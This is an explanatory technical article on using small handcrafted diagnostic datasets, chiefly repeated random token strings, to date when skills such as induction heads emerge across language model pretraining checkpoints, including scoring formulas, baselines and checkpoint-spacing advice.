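# Targeted diagnostic datasets for tracking known skills across language model checkpoints

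## What a diagnostic dataset is and what it means to isolate a skill's onset

A diagnostic dataset is a small handcrafted set of inputs that tests a language model for one known skill, such as repeating a sequence or matching a verb to its subject. Researchers run the same dataset on many copies of one model, saved at different points in its training. The skill's onset is the point at which the score first rises under some stated rule. The method works only for skills that someone can already describe well enough to write inputs for, and the measured onset is only as reliable as the link between the score and the skill. A score may rise because the skill has formed, or because the model has improved at something else that helps it on the same inputs. A dataset isolates a skill to the degree that its score changes when that skill forms and for no other reason.

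### Language models and their checkpoints

A language model predicts the next token in a text by giving a probability to every token that might come next. Tokens may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Its unit is the nat. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats, which is roughly where an untrained model starts.

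Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text, and each layer in a stack adds something to it. Within the layers, attention heads move information from one position to another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) separates how much weight a head puts on each earlier position from what it copies from there. The readout, which follows the last layer, is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final hidden state by a token's row gives that token's logit, a raw score, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

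Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which an optimiser adjusts the model's weights after each batch from a large body of text to lower the loss. Each adjustment is called an update, or step, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a particular step. Much of the research on checkpoints uses Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from the first steps to step 143,000.

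### Why average loss hides most skills

Developers track pretraining by the loss averaged over many tokens, which falls smoothly for most of training. Learning a single skill barely changes this average. If a skill matters for one token in ten thousand and cuts the loss there by 3 nats, the average falls by 0.0003 nats. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) make the same point about arithmetic, whose emergence they expect to be "microscopic" on the loss curve.

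The best evidence on what makes up the smooth loss curve comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They carried out more than 110 pretraining runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text, and recorded the loss on individual tokens in a fixed validation set. A typical token's loss stayed flat, dropped within a short interval, and levelled off again. The drop for a given token tended to come at about the same time in independent runs, but the timing varied widely between tokens. The distribution of those times was enough to reconstruct the slope of the average curve, so the average seems to be smooth because it combines many small drops that happen at different times.

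In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, one change is large enough to see in the loss curve. The curve has a bump between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, when induction heads also form. This is the only stretch where the curve doesn't bend the way a loss curve normally does.

Researchers use handcrafted inputs rather than just watching single-token losses because one token in natural text can depend on several skills at once. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) encountered this problem in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, using a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by the shape of their loss curves, the groups matched digit positions, but the skill of carrying a digit stayed hidden until they also split each loss change by direction of movement in the weights. They call their method bottom-up because it looks for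 breakthroughs without naming them beforehand. A diagnostic dataset is top-down. It cannot reveal a skill nobody thought of, but it lets researchers control what else the inputs require.

General benchmarks are the other substitute, but they work poorly early in pretraining. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025), the plan for a contest in designing early evaluations, notes that hard benchmarks give no discriminating signal for models under 7 billion parameters during roughly the first 200 billion tokens. Induction heads form long before that. Small choices of set-up can also obscure the signal. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six Norwegian models under two reasonable set-ups and got largely opposite rankings. They then judge set-ups by whether scores rise with training, are clearly above chance, and rank models consistently.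 These criteria are sensible for choosing training data, but a score that mixes a dozen skills could satisfy all of them.

Some evidence suggests that benchmarks mix skills. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Capability benchmarks often correlated as strongly with benchmarks for a different concept as with those for their own. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. These were finished, instruction-tuned models, so the result applies to checkpoints only by analogy. The problem is probably worse during pretraining, when many skills improve together.

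### Three small datasets

The simplest of the three datasets consists of random token sequences written twice, such as *fig owl jam nine fig owl jam nine*. Knowledge of English doesn't help a model predict the first copy. In the second copy, the model can predict *owl* after *fig* by looking back to the first, where *owl* followed *fig*. Olsson and colleagues chose random tokens because, on ordinary text, an attention head could score well by attending to any earlier word that plausibly comes next.

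The in-context learning score requires no specially written inputs, so the main design choice is which token positions to compare. The 500th token of a long document should be easier to predict than the 50th, because by then the text has established names, a topic and a style. The score is the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th. A model with losses of 3.0 and 2.6 nats at those positions would score 0.4. Olsson and colleagues, who introduced the measure, concede that this definition of in-context learning "fails to isolate specific behaviors of interest".

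A minimal pair tests syntax with two sentences that differ by one small edit, only one of which is acceptable, such as *The cats annoy Tim* and *The cats annoys Tim*. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), the source of this example, contains 67 paradigms (sets of pairs built on one grammatical contrast) with 1,000 pairs each. Higher probability indicates acceptability only if the two sentences match in length and wording, because a long sentence or a rare word lowers the probability regardless of grammar. The sentences in a minimal pair are similar enough that these effects mostly cancel out.

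### The induction circuit

Induction has the best-understood mechanism of the skills these datasets test. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Where a head attends depends on how a query, computed at the current position, compares with a key computed at each position it can attend to. If the current token is *fig*, the head must attend to the token that came after an earlier *fig*. The key at that position must therefore carry information about the token before it, which an earlier layer has to put there.

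Elhage and colleagues worked out how small two-layer models solve this. A previous-token head in the first layer copies each token's identity one position forward. The induction head in the second layer then looks for a position whose copied token matches the current one, attends to it, and copies the token found there to the output. On the string *fig owl jam fig owl*, with a marker at the start, it goes like this:

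| Position | Token | Copied in by the previous-token head | What the induction head does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fig | start marker | finds no match, rests on the start marker |
| 2 | owl | fig | finds no match, rests on the start marker |
| 3 | jam | owl | finds no match, rests on the start marker |
| 4 | fig | jam | matches *fig* at position 2, raises the logit of *owl* |
| 5 | owl | fig | matches *owl* at position 3, raises the logit of *jam* |

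At position 4, the head attends to position 2, where the copied *fig* is, rather than to the earlier *fig* at position 1. The token at position 2 is the answer. The same rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A standard one-layer model has no induction heads because it has no earlier layer to do the copying.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, divide the circuit more finely, into five operations: attend to the previous token, copy it forward, read the right parts of the hidden state, match, and copy to the output. They trained two-layer models on a synthetic labelling task and found that these operations form three groups which develop together. Each group improves fairly smoothly when the other two are already in place. The abrupt jump appears when all three have to develop at the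 same time, so the finished skill can appear suddenly even if the underlying progress is gradual.

### Four tests of isolation

Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing the test claims to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence for it. They recommend measuring "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon", and they point to an older standard, under which a test should correlate with tests of similar things and only with those. For the onset of a single skill, these ideas translate into four tests:

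1. The score stays at a known floor while the model lacks the skill.
2. The score rises when the skill forms.
3. The score does not rise for other reasons.
4. The score moves when an intervention moves the skill.

The floor, meaning the score a model gets without the skill, often differs from chance. Random guessing gets 50% on minimal pairs, but Warstadt and colleagues found that a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, got 61.2% on BLiMP overall. Its scores by category ranged from 36.9% on ellipsis to 79.5% on irregular verb forms. A checkpoint that scores 60% may therefore have learned word sequences but no syntax. For induction, a one-layer model's score can serve as the floor because the induction circuit cannot exist in a single layer.

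To check that a score rises when the skill forms, a researcher needs evidence of the skill that is separate from the score. Otherwise the argument is circular. Such evidence exists for the induction circuit, because Elhage and colleagues could identify the heads from their weights and then confirm that they worked on random repeated tokens. An onset measured by accuracy can also come late because, as Qian and colleagues point out, accuracy doesn't reflect a correct answer's rising probability until it exceeds that of the alternatives.

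Scores can rise for reasons other than gaining the skill, even when the model gets worse. When Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time from small attention-only models, removing an induction head lowered the in-context learning score, as expected, but removing most other heads raised it. Their explanation is that losing these other heads damaged the model's ordinary predictions, which left more room for context to improve them.

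Interventions give the strongest evidence. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the previous token's key, which replaces what a previous-token head does. One-layer models then showed the jump in in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and deeper models showed it earlier. Olsson and colleagues consider this weak evidence for large models. It also shows only that the score depends on induction heads, and the score could depend on other skills too. Singh and colleagues intervened during training by holding chosen activations at fixed values. When they supplied the first layer's computation from the start, the abrupt drop in loss took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. Interventions are still uncommon in research on syntax. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles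 and found that 19% used them.

### Scores from inside the model and scores from its outputs

An internal score measures a component of the model directly. For instance, Singh and colleagues feed in a sequence of the form *A 0 B 1 A* and measure how much more a head attends from the last *A* to the *0* than to the *1*. An output-based score uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. A repeated sequence of random tokens allows either kind, since a researcher can look at the heads' attention or count how many tokens of the second copy the whole model predicts correctly. The in-context learning score and BLiMP accuracy are both output-based.

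A head can attend to the right token without affecting the prediction, so Olsson and colleagues adopted a two-part definition of an induction head. Prefix matching concerns where the head attends, and copying concerns whether its output raises the logit of the attended token. One head that helps with translation in their 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. They guess that later layers process its output further.

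Output-based scores have a different weakness because they depend on the readout, which is still changing early in training. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia-1B at step 1,000 the prompt *The keys to the cabinet*. With the checkpoint's own readout, the model ranked *is* above *are*. When they kept the same hidden state but used the readout from the end of training, *are* ranked higher. An output-based test at step 1,000 would have recorded a failure, although the hidden state already separated the two answers.

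Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found a similar order in two Pythia models. The training signal concentrated on the directions that encode subject–verb agreement before accuracy on BLiMP's agreement pairs rose fastest. They located those directions with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, and warn that the model may never use information that a probe can recover. An onset measured inside the model can therefore fall at a different checkpoint from one measured in its outputs, even if both measurements are correct.

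## Deciding which checkpoints to save and measure

A diagnostic dataset can show only that a skill appeared between two checkpoints, not exactly when. If a score is at its floor at step 512 and far above it at step 1,000, the skill appeared somewhere in those 488 updates, and better test inputs won't narrow the range. If two skills appear in the same gap, the scores can't show which came first. Whoever trains the model has to decide which checkpoints to save before seeing any scores, and most researchers who run these tests use checkpoints that someone else chose.

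### Even spacing and doubling

Olsson and colleagues used both common kinds of snapshot spacing, even and doubling. They trained their small models, of one to six layers, for 10,000 steps (about 10 billion tokens) and saved a snapshot every 50 steps. In these models the jump in induction heads and in-context learning ran from roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens, so about 40 of the 200 snapshots fall inside it. For their six larger models, of 13 million to 13 billion parameters, they had only 14 or 15 snapshots each, at doubling steps from 32 to 131,072 plus one or two at the end. Step 2,048 comes at 2.15 billion tokens, and in the four smallest of these models the next snapshot comes at 4.3 billion, so much of the jump could have happened between the two.

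Olsson and colleagues warn that co-occurrence across only 15 snapshots is "less surprising and weaker evidence", and that the shapes of the curves are harder to judge. A rough calculation supports the first point. If two unrelated jumps each began at random in one of the 14 gaps between 15 snapshots, they would share a gap one time in 14. With 200 snapshots, they would share one only one time in 199. Real skills probably start mostly in the early gaps, which makes coincidences more likely still.

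Doubling the step number between checkpoints is still useful when nobody knows even roughly when a skill will appear. Thirteen checkpoints cover steps 32 to 131,072, and they date any skill that appears in that range to within a factor of two. Evenly spaced checkpoints give the same absolute precision throughout training, but most of them fall late, when many simple skills have already formed. Once there is a rough estimate of when the skill appears, the best plan is to keep doubling until close to that step, save densely around it, and then widen the gaps again.

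The step at which a paper reports a change often depends on which checkpoints it measured. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tested how well Pythia models separate the senses of an ambiguous word, such as *lamb* in *marinated lamb* and *friendly lamb*. They report marked shifts at steps 1,000 and 2,000. For most model sizes they used 20 checkpoints, including four consecutive ones at steps 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000. The shift reported at step 1,000 could therefore have happened at any point after step 512. Using all 154 public checkpoints, as they did for the smallest model, doesn't locate this shift more precisely, because Pythia has none between steps 512 and 1,000.

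Much coarser sampling can suit other questions. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) covers up to the first trillion training tokens of several open models with about 20 checkpoints each, roughly one every 20 billion tokens. That spacing may be enough to order skills that take hundreds of billions of tokens to learn, but it cannot show when induction heads form, because they would already be present at the first trained checkpoint.

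### Which open models have early checkpoints

Few open models have checkpoints early enough to show induction heads forming. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) considered Pythia the only available family with such checkpoints. The first version of OLMo, a fully open family from the research institute AI2, has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, but they judged that its first, after 4 billion tokens, is probably too late. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) had earlier ruled out BLOOM for the same reason in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*.

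Newer releases are only slightly better. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds nine training runs for each of five Pythia sizes, up to 410 million parameters, all with the original checkpoint schedule. He et al. surveyed other suites in October 2026 and still chose Pythia as their main family, with OLMo 2 as a check on a different architecture. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives the checkpoint spacing for two recent models, OLMo 3 and Apertus.

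| Model family | Early checkpoints | Tokens at the first one after step 0 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and PolyPythias | steps 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 | 2 million | *PolyPythias* |
| OLMo 2 | some before step 1,000 | depends on model size | He and colleagues |
| OLMo, first version | every 1,000 steps | 4 billion | Aoyama and colleagues |
| OLMo 3 7B | about every 4 billion tokens | 4.2 billion | *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* |
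| TinyLlama | from step 5,000 | 10 billion | He and colleagues |
| SmolLM3 | every 40,000 steps | 94 billion | He and colleagues |
| Apertus-8B | about every 210 billion tokens | 210 billion | *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* |

AI2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* is a separate set of checkpoints for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, taken from a second run that started from the original step 0. AI2 warns that performance may differ slightly from the first run because training is not deterministic. Both runs have checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so anyone who wants to join the runs into one curve should first check whether their scores on the diagnostic dataset agree at those three steps.

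GPT-2 is an older alternative. *PolyPythias* describes a 2021 release of ten GPT-2 runs, at 124 and 355 million parameters, with 600 checkpoints each. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists GPT-2 small checkpoints at steps including 10, 50, 100, 150, 200, 500 and 1,000. It helps to check how a suite labels its checkpoints before using it. For example, Amber, from the LLM360 project, numbers them from 0 to 359 instead of giving the training step.

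### Predicting the onset of induction heads

Someone training a new model can do better than a general-purpose grid. Aoyama and colleagues found that two settings, both known before training starts, predict when induction heads form. One is the batch size *B*, the number of sequences the model processes in each update. The other is the context length *C*, the number of tokens in each sequence. Their law has two equivalent forms:

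- updates to onset = *T* / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)
- tokens to onset = *T* × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

The constant *T* is e^13.26, or about 574,000. The second form follows from the first, because the number of tokens is the number of updates times *B* times *C*.

The law is based on 35 models. Aoyama and colleagues trained 29 of these on a billion tokens of web text each, saving 30 checkpoints per run, starting at 250,000 tokens. These were GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters. The other six are Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers dated each onset by fitting a breakpoint to the prefix-matching score, which measures how strongly a head attends where an induction head would. They fitted the exponents by ordinary linear regression on the logarithms. They left out three models with contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens because no induction heads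 formed in them.

Predicted and observed onsets, counted in tokens, correlate at .986. This correlation somewhat overstates how well the law predicts, because both onsets are calculated using tokens per update, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million across the models. The two would correlate fairly well even if the law predicted the number of updates poorly. Cross-validation is a harder test. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to 28 models at a time and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. The law still did well, explaining between 77% and 93% of the variance in each of the five rounds.

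Model size had no detectable effect on the number of updates needed. Its exponent was −0.003 (p = .97), but the 95% interval runs from −0.130 to 0.125, so a model 100 times larger could still need between about 0.55 and 1.8 times as many updates. Above 350 million parameters, the evidence comes only from Pythia, where all sizes share the same batch size, context length and coarse set of checkpoints. Those checkpoints may be too far apart to show a modest effect of size.

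To check the effect of random initialisation, Aoyama and colleagues trained six combinations of batch size and context length with two more seeds each. The results varied little between seeds. If the values they tabulate are base-10 logarithms of the number of updates, as their size suggests, the standard deviations correspond to a variation of 2% to 16% in the number of updates. On that assumption, the law's error is larger than the variation between seeds. For example, with a batch size of 16 and a context length of 2,048, the law predicts about 1,800 updates, but the three runs averaged about 2,900.

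### A worked example

Pythia's training used batches of 1,024 sequences and a context of 2,048 tokens, so *B*^0.37 is about 13 and *C*^0.62 is about 113. Dividing 574,000 by their product gives an onset at about 390 updates. Each update covers 2.1 million tokens, which puts the onset at about 0.8 billion tokens. The data used to fit the law included the Pythia models, so this calculation is an illustration, not an independent test.

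Pythia's checkpoints near that point are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, or 0.54, 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens, so a breakpoint at step 390 is interpolated from scores at a few widely spaced steps. Aoyama and Wilcox dated the same transition in Pythia to 2 billion tokens, using the first checkpoint above a threshold. The two dates don't really conflict, because the fitted breakpoint marks the start of the rise, while the threshold marks a later point, which is then rounded up to the next checkpoint.

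For a new run with these settings, a reasonable plan would be:

1. Save step 0 and the doubling steps up to 128, to establish the floor.
2. Save every 25 updates from step 150 to step 1,000.
3. Widen the gaps after that, for instance to every 250 updates until step 3,000.

The dense stretch contains 35 checkpoints, while Pythia has three in the same range. It is wide because the predicted onset could easily be off by a factor of 1.6, and because the onset differs between scores. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the law to repeated-sequence accuracy, the share of the second copy that the whole model predicts correctly. That fit puts the onset at about 450 updates instead of 390. The difference grows as batches get smaller. At a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024, the onset comes at about 9,200 updates instead of 2,900.

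If storage is a problem, a researcher can run the dataset during training and keep only the scores, but then nobody can run a better test on those checkpoints later.

### Updates or tokens on the axis

A larger batch brings the onset earlier in updates but later in tokens. The law gives these dates for a context of 2,048:

| Batch size (sequences) | Updates to onset | Tokens to onset |
|---|---|---|
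| 64 | 1,090 | 143 million |
| 256 | 650 | 342 million |
| 1,024 | 390 | 819 million |

A larger batch makes each update more useful, because averaging over more sequences gives a less noisy estimate of which way to move the weights, but the benefit grows more slowly than the batch. Doubling the batch cuts the number of updates before a skill appears by about 23% and raises the number of tokens by about 55%. Doubling the context cuts the updates by about 35% and raises the tokens by about 30%. If every token counted equally, doubling the batch would halve the updates and leave the tokens unchanged, whereas if only the number of updates mattered, it would leave the updates unchanged and double the tokens.

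Saying that induction heads form "earlier" in one model than in another means little unless the axis is named, such as updates or tokens, because the choice of axis can reverse the order of two runs. It also makes timings from different projects hard to compare. Aoyama and Wilcox found the transition at 64 million tokens in small GPT-2 models and at 2 billion in Pythia. Under the law, differences in batch size and context length can account for much of this thirtyfold gap, which might otherwise look like an effect of model size or data. It is safest to report updates, tokens, batch size and context length together so that readers can convert between the axes.

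Larger batches also seem to help less beyond a certain size. Aoyama and colleagues note that at a context length of 1,024, the number of updates before onset changes little once the batch exceeds 128 sequences. In their three-seed averages, going from 128 to 512 sequences cut that number by about 16%, while the law predicts 40%. They connect this to a critical batch size, beyond which extra sequences barely improve the direction of an update. For very large batches, the law probably puts the onset too early.

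### When longer contexts delay induction heads

The law predicts that doubling the context length makes an induction head form in a third less time, which conflicts with a theoretical result. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that, in a simplified setting, the time to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would quadruple it.

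Their task shows the model *N* pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again, and the model has to output its label. They use a stripped-down two-layer transformer that starts with all weights at zero. In this set-up, training can change only 19 independent quantities, and three of them make up the induction head. These three form in a fixed order:

1. The output layer learns to copy out whatever the second attention layer retrieves. At this stage attention is uniform, so it retrieves an average over the whole context in which the right label has a weight of roughly 1/*N*. The signal is weak, and this step takes time proportional to *N*.
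2. The second layer learns to match the repeated item. It depends on the untrained first layer, which passes on only a faint trace of which item came before each label. Its training signal is therefore of order 1/*N*², and this step takes time proportional to *N*².
3. The first layer learns to attend to the previous position. With the other two parts in place the signal is strong, so this step follows quickly.

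The proof of the quadratic bound assumes that only these three quantities can change, that all inputs are orthogonal to one another, and that the repeated item always comes from the last pair. Simulated training times followed the predicted curve. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) counted the training steps until accuracy reached 5% on a similar associative-recall task. They too found that longer contexts delayed the skill, as Aoyama and colleagues acknowledge.

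Aoyama and colleagues reconcile these findings with their own by separating three effects of a longer context. It puts more tokens into each update and, in natural text, includes more repeated word pairs. Both help induction heads form. It also makes retrieval harder, because the right token is further away and there are more tokens to pick from. They think the first two effects outweigh the third in ordinary language modelling, while associative recall mostly isolates the third.

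The details of the proof support this reading. Muşat and colleagues score the model only on the final label, so a longer sequence brings no extra predictions to learn from. They also assume that every update uses the entire data distribution, so there is no noise for a larger batch to remove. Their set-up therefore includes the added retrieval difficulty of a longer context but not its main benefit. The quadratic result is good evidence that this difficulty slows the formation of induction heads, but it provides little evidence about the net effect of a longer context in pretraining.

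In runs with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that the onset moved later again at the longest contexts. They suggest that the first two effects level off while retrieval keeps getting harder, but call this only a plausible explanation. If they are right, the law holds only up to some context length, which nobody has yet determined.

The models of Olsson and colleagues allow a rough check of the law. They used a context of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per update, which implies a batch of about 128 sequences. For those settings the law predicts a start at about 360 updates, or 0.37 billion tokens. The jump in the small models began at around 1 billion tokens, nearly three times as many. Harder retrieval could explain the delay, but so could the learning rate, which was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, or the different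 way of marking the start. For contexts well beyond 2,048 tokens, it seems wise to treat the law's figure as probably too early and to keep saving checkpoints at short intervals until several times that many updates have passed.

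## Repeated random tokens as a test for induction heads

Strings of random tokens written out twice are the easiest of the three datasets to build, since a short script can produce them from any vocabulary. Researchers can misread the results by measuring attention at the wrong position, or by counting a fall in loss as induction when the model has only become more likely to predict tokens that are already in the text.

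### Building the strings

The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw *n* random tokens, leaving out the most common and the least common in the vocabulary.
2. Write the string two or more times in a row.
3. Put the model's start-of-text token in front.
4. Run the checkpoint on the result, and keep every head's attention weights and the probabilities at every position.
5. For each head, average the attention that tokens in the later copies pay to the token after their earlier occurrence.
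6. Do the same for more strings, and average again.

Random tokens prevent a model from relying on memorised word sequences. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion ordered pairs, most of which are rare or absent in any text, so a model that predicts the second copy of a random sequence must get the order from the first. Very common tokens would weaken the test, because a comma or *the* is a plausible guess almost anywhere, and the model may have seen the rarest tokens too seldom in training to handle them at all. This is probably why Olsson and colleagues excluded both. Heads can attend to the start token when no other token is relevant. Without it, some heads that matched prefixes on real text got anomalously low scores on the test strings.

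Olsson and colleagues used four copies of a 25-token random string and averaged over 10 examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used two copies of a 50-token string and averaged over 1,000 examples. They used TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting transformers. Aoyama and colleagues took the 50-token length from the same library, but shortened the string to half the context length for models with contexts under 100 tokens.

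The number of examples matters more than the number of copies. Ten four-copy examples give 750 scored tokens, while 1,000 two-copy examples give 50,000. For an accuracy near 50%, the standard errors are about 1.8 and 0.2 percentage points respectively, and somewhat more if errors within a string tend to occur together. Ten examples are plenty for recognising a strong head in a finished model. Near an onset, the larger sample is worth the small amount of extra compute because it makes it easier to tell whether a score has risen above its floor. Using the same strings at every checkpoint also keeps sampling noise from looking like a change in the model.

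Both recipes share a weakness that is easy to fix. If every string has 50 tokens, the correct position to attend to is always 49 positions back, so a head that always attended there would get a perfect score without matching any tokens. Ordinary pretraining is unlikely to produce such a head, but drawing a different length for each string rules it out. The string must also be short enough for the heads to attend across its full length. In the larger models of Olsson and colleagues, some heads could attend only within a fixed window of recent tokens, so they cannot score on a string longer than that window.

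### Where an induction head should attend

The target is the token *after* the earlier occurrence of the current token. For a string of *n* tokens written twice, the prefix-matching score of a head is

prefix-matching score = (1/*n*) × the sum, for *i* from *n* + 1 to 2*n*, of *a*(*i*, *i* − *n* + 1)

where *a*(*i*, *j*) is the attention that the head pays from position *i* to position *j*. In *fig owl jam nine fig owl jam nine*, *n* is 4. At the second *owl*, in position 6, the target is position 3, which holds *jam*. The start token moves every position along by one and leaves the distances unchanged.

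A sentence in the appendix of Olsson and colleagues gives the wrong attention target. It describes attention back to "the tokens that preceded the same token in earlier repeats", which at the second *owl* would be the first *fig*. Their formal definition contains the same error, although the sentence after it correctly describes the head as attending to the token that induction would suggest comes next. According to the paper's change log, an edit in September 2022 introduced the error by replacing the correct phrase, "tokens that were preceded by the current token".

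Implementing the appendix sentence literally gives a perfect induction head a score of zero. A quick way to catch this error is to average the attention separately at *n* − 1, *n* and *n* + 1 positions back. An induction head is high only at *n* − 1. A head that is high at *n* is instead attending to the earlier copy of the current token.

With four copies, a token in the last copy has three earlier occurrences and therefore three targets. The attention to all three should be added up before averaging over tokens. An average over single attention weights could not exceed 0.5, because the 75 tokens in the later copies have 150 targets in total and each token's attention sums to 1, yet Olsson and colleagues report a head with a score of 0.94.

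### Copying, accuracy and rank

The copying score tests whether a head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues compute it on 25 random tokens without a repeat:

1. Multiply the head's output by the readout, which gives the amount that the head adds directly to each token's logit.
2. Subtract the mean of these amounts, and set the negative ones to zero. Call what remains for token *t* its rise, *z*(*t*).
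3. Compare the rise of the attended token with the rises of all the tokens in the string.

They give the range of this ratio as 0 to 0.5 and stretch it to run from −1 to 1. A formula that fits their description is

copying score = 4 × *z*(attended) / (*z*(attended) + the sum of *z* over the string) − 1

A head that raises only the attended token scores 1, and one that raises only other tokens scores −1. A head with no preference, which raises all 25 tokens equally, has a ratio of 1/26 and scores about −0.85, not zero.

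Aoyama and colleagues compute a close variant, which they call logit attribution, on the repeated string. Both versions measure only what the head adds directly to the logits, so they miss any contribution that later layers transform before it reaches the readout.

Two more scores use the whole model's predictions in the second copy:

- repeated-sequence accuracy = the share of positions from *n* + 1 to 2*n* at which the model's most probable token is the correct one
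- mean rank = the average place of the correct token, over the same positions, when the model's logits put the whole vocabulary in order, with 1 as the best

Even perfect induction cannot predict the first token of the second copy, because nothing before it signals that a repeat is about to begin. If each copy has 50 tokens, accuracy on the second copy therefore cannot exceed about 98%. The first token can also badly distort the mean rank, adding 500 if the model ranks it 25,000th. Leaving it out of both scores avoids the problem.

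### What a model without induction scores

A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each of the *i* tokens it can attend to a weight of 1/*i*. Its average prefix-matching score over the second copy of a 50-token string is about 0.014. For 25 tokens written four times, the score is about 0.031, because tokens in the third and fourth copies have more than one target. Both baselines are well below 0.1, so even a score that low is meaningful.

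Chance scores are much higher with very short contexts. In a model with a context of four tokens, attention spread evenly gives each token a weight of 0.25. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that, to be above chance at the 1% level, a head must score at least 0.72 with a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 with 8 and 0.16 with 16. They used these thresholds to rule out induction heads in their models with those contexts, although the raw scores looked fairly high.

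A checkpoint's loss on the second copy can fall well below the 10.8 nats of even guessing while the model still cannot tell which of the 50 tokens comes next. Suppose that it has learned only to expect tokens that have already appeared. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 50 tokens of the first copy, its loss on the second copy is the natural logarithm of 50, or 3.9 nats. That is a drop of 6.9 nats, nearly two thirds of the way to zero.

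The same tendency affects the other whole-model scores to very different degrees. The last column of the table shows the loss on a second copy that has the same tokens in a new order.

| What the model does | Loss, repeated copy | Accuracy, repeated copy | Mean rank, repeated copy | Loss, shuffled copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads probability over the whole vocabulary | 10.8 | about 0% | about 25,000 | 10.8 |
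| Favours the 50 tokens already seen | 3.9 | 2% | about 25 | 3.9 |
| Performs induction | near 0 | 98% | 1 to 2 | above 3.9 |

Mean rank is affected most. It improves a thousandfold before any induction takes place, and the later drop from 25 to 1 would be invisible on a linear axis. Accuracy hardly changes over the same period, so it is the least likely of the three metrics to make early improvement look like induction.

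Comparing the loss on the second copy with the loss on the first doesn't help, because the drop would overstate induction by even more. Once the model has learned which tokens are common, its loss on the first copy usually exceeds 10.8 nats, since most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare and the model gives them a lower probability than a uniform guess would.

### The shuffled second copy

The best control is a matching set of strings in which the second half contains the same tokens as the first in a new random order. A model that only favours tokens it has already seen does equally well on both sets, but induction helps only when the order repeats. The loss on the shuffled half minus the loss on the repeated half therefore stays close to zero until the model starts to use order, and rises when induction begins. The subtraction also removes the effect of subtler strategies, such as tracking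 which tokens the second half has already used, which could reduce the loss to about 3.0 nats on both sets.

Induction widens the gap both by lowering the loss on the repeated copy and by raising the loss on the shuffled copy, where the model now confidently predicts the wrong token. Olsson and colleagues saw this rise in loss in ordinary text. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, *Mrs Dursley* appears twice before *Mrs Potter*, and the models became worse at predicting *Potter* there while induction heads were forming. It is best to plot both losses along with the gap, to show which one changed.

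A random shuffle of 50 tokens keeps about one neighbouring pair in its original order on average, so the script should reject any shuffle that keeps one. The shuffled strings are also useful for measuring attention scores. Each token still appears earlier with another token after it, so an induction head should still attend to that following token, while a head that attends a fixed distance back will miss it. Some drop in the score is normal, because many induction heads match on several preceding tokens, and after a shuffle only the current token matches.

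### Evidence that models pass through an intermediate stage

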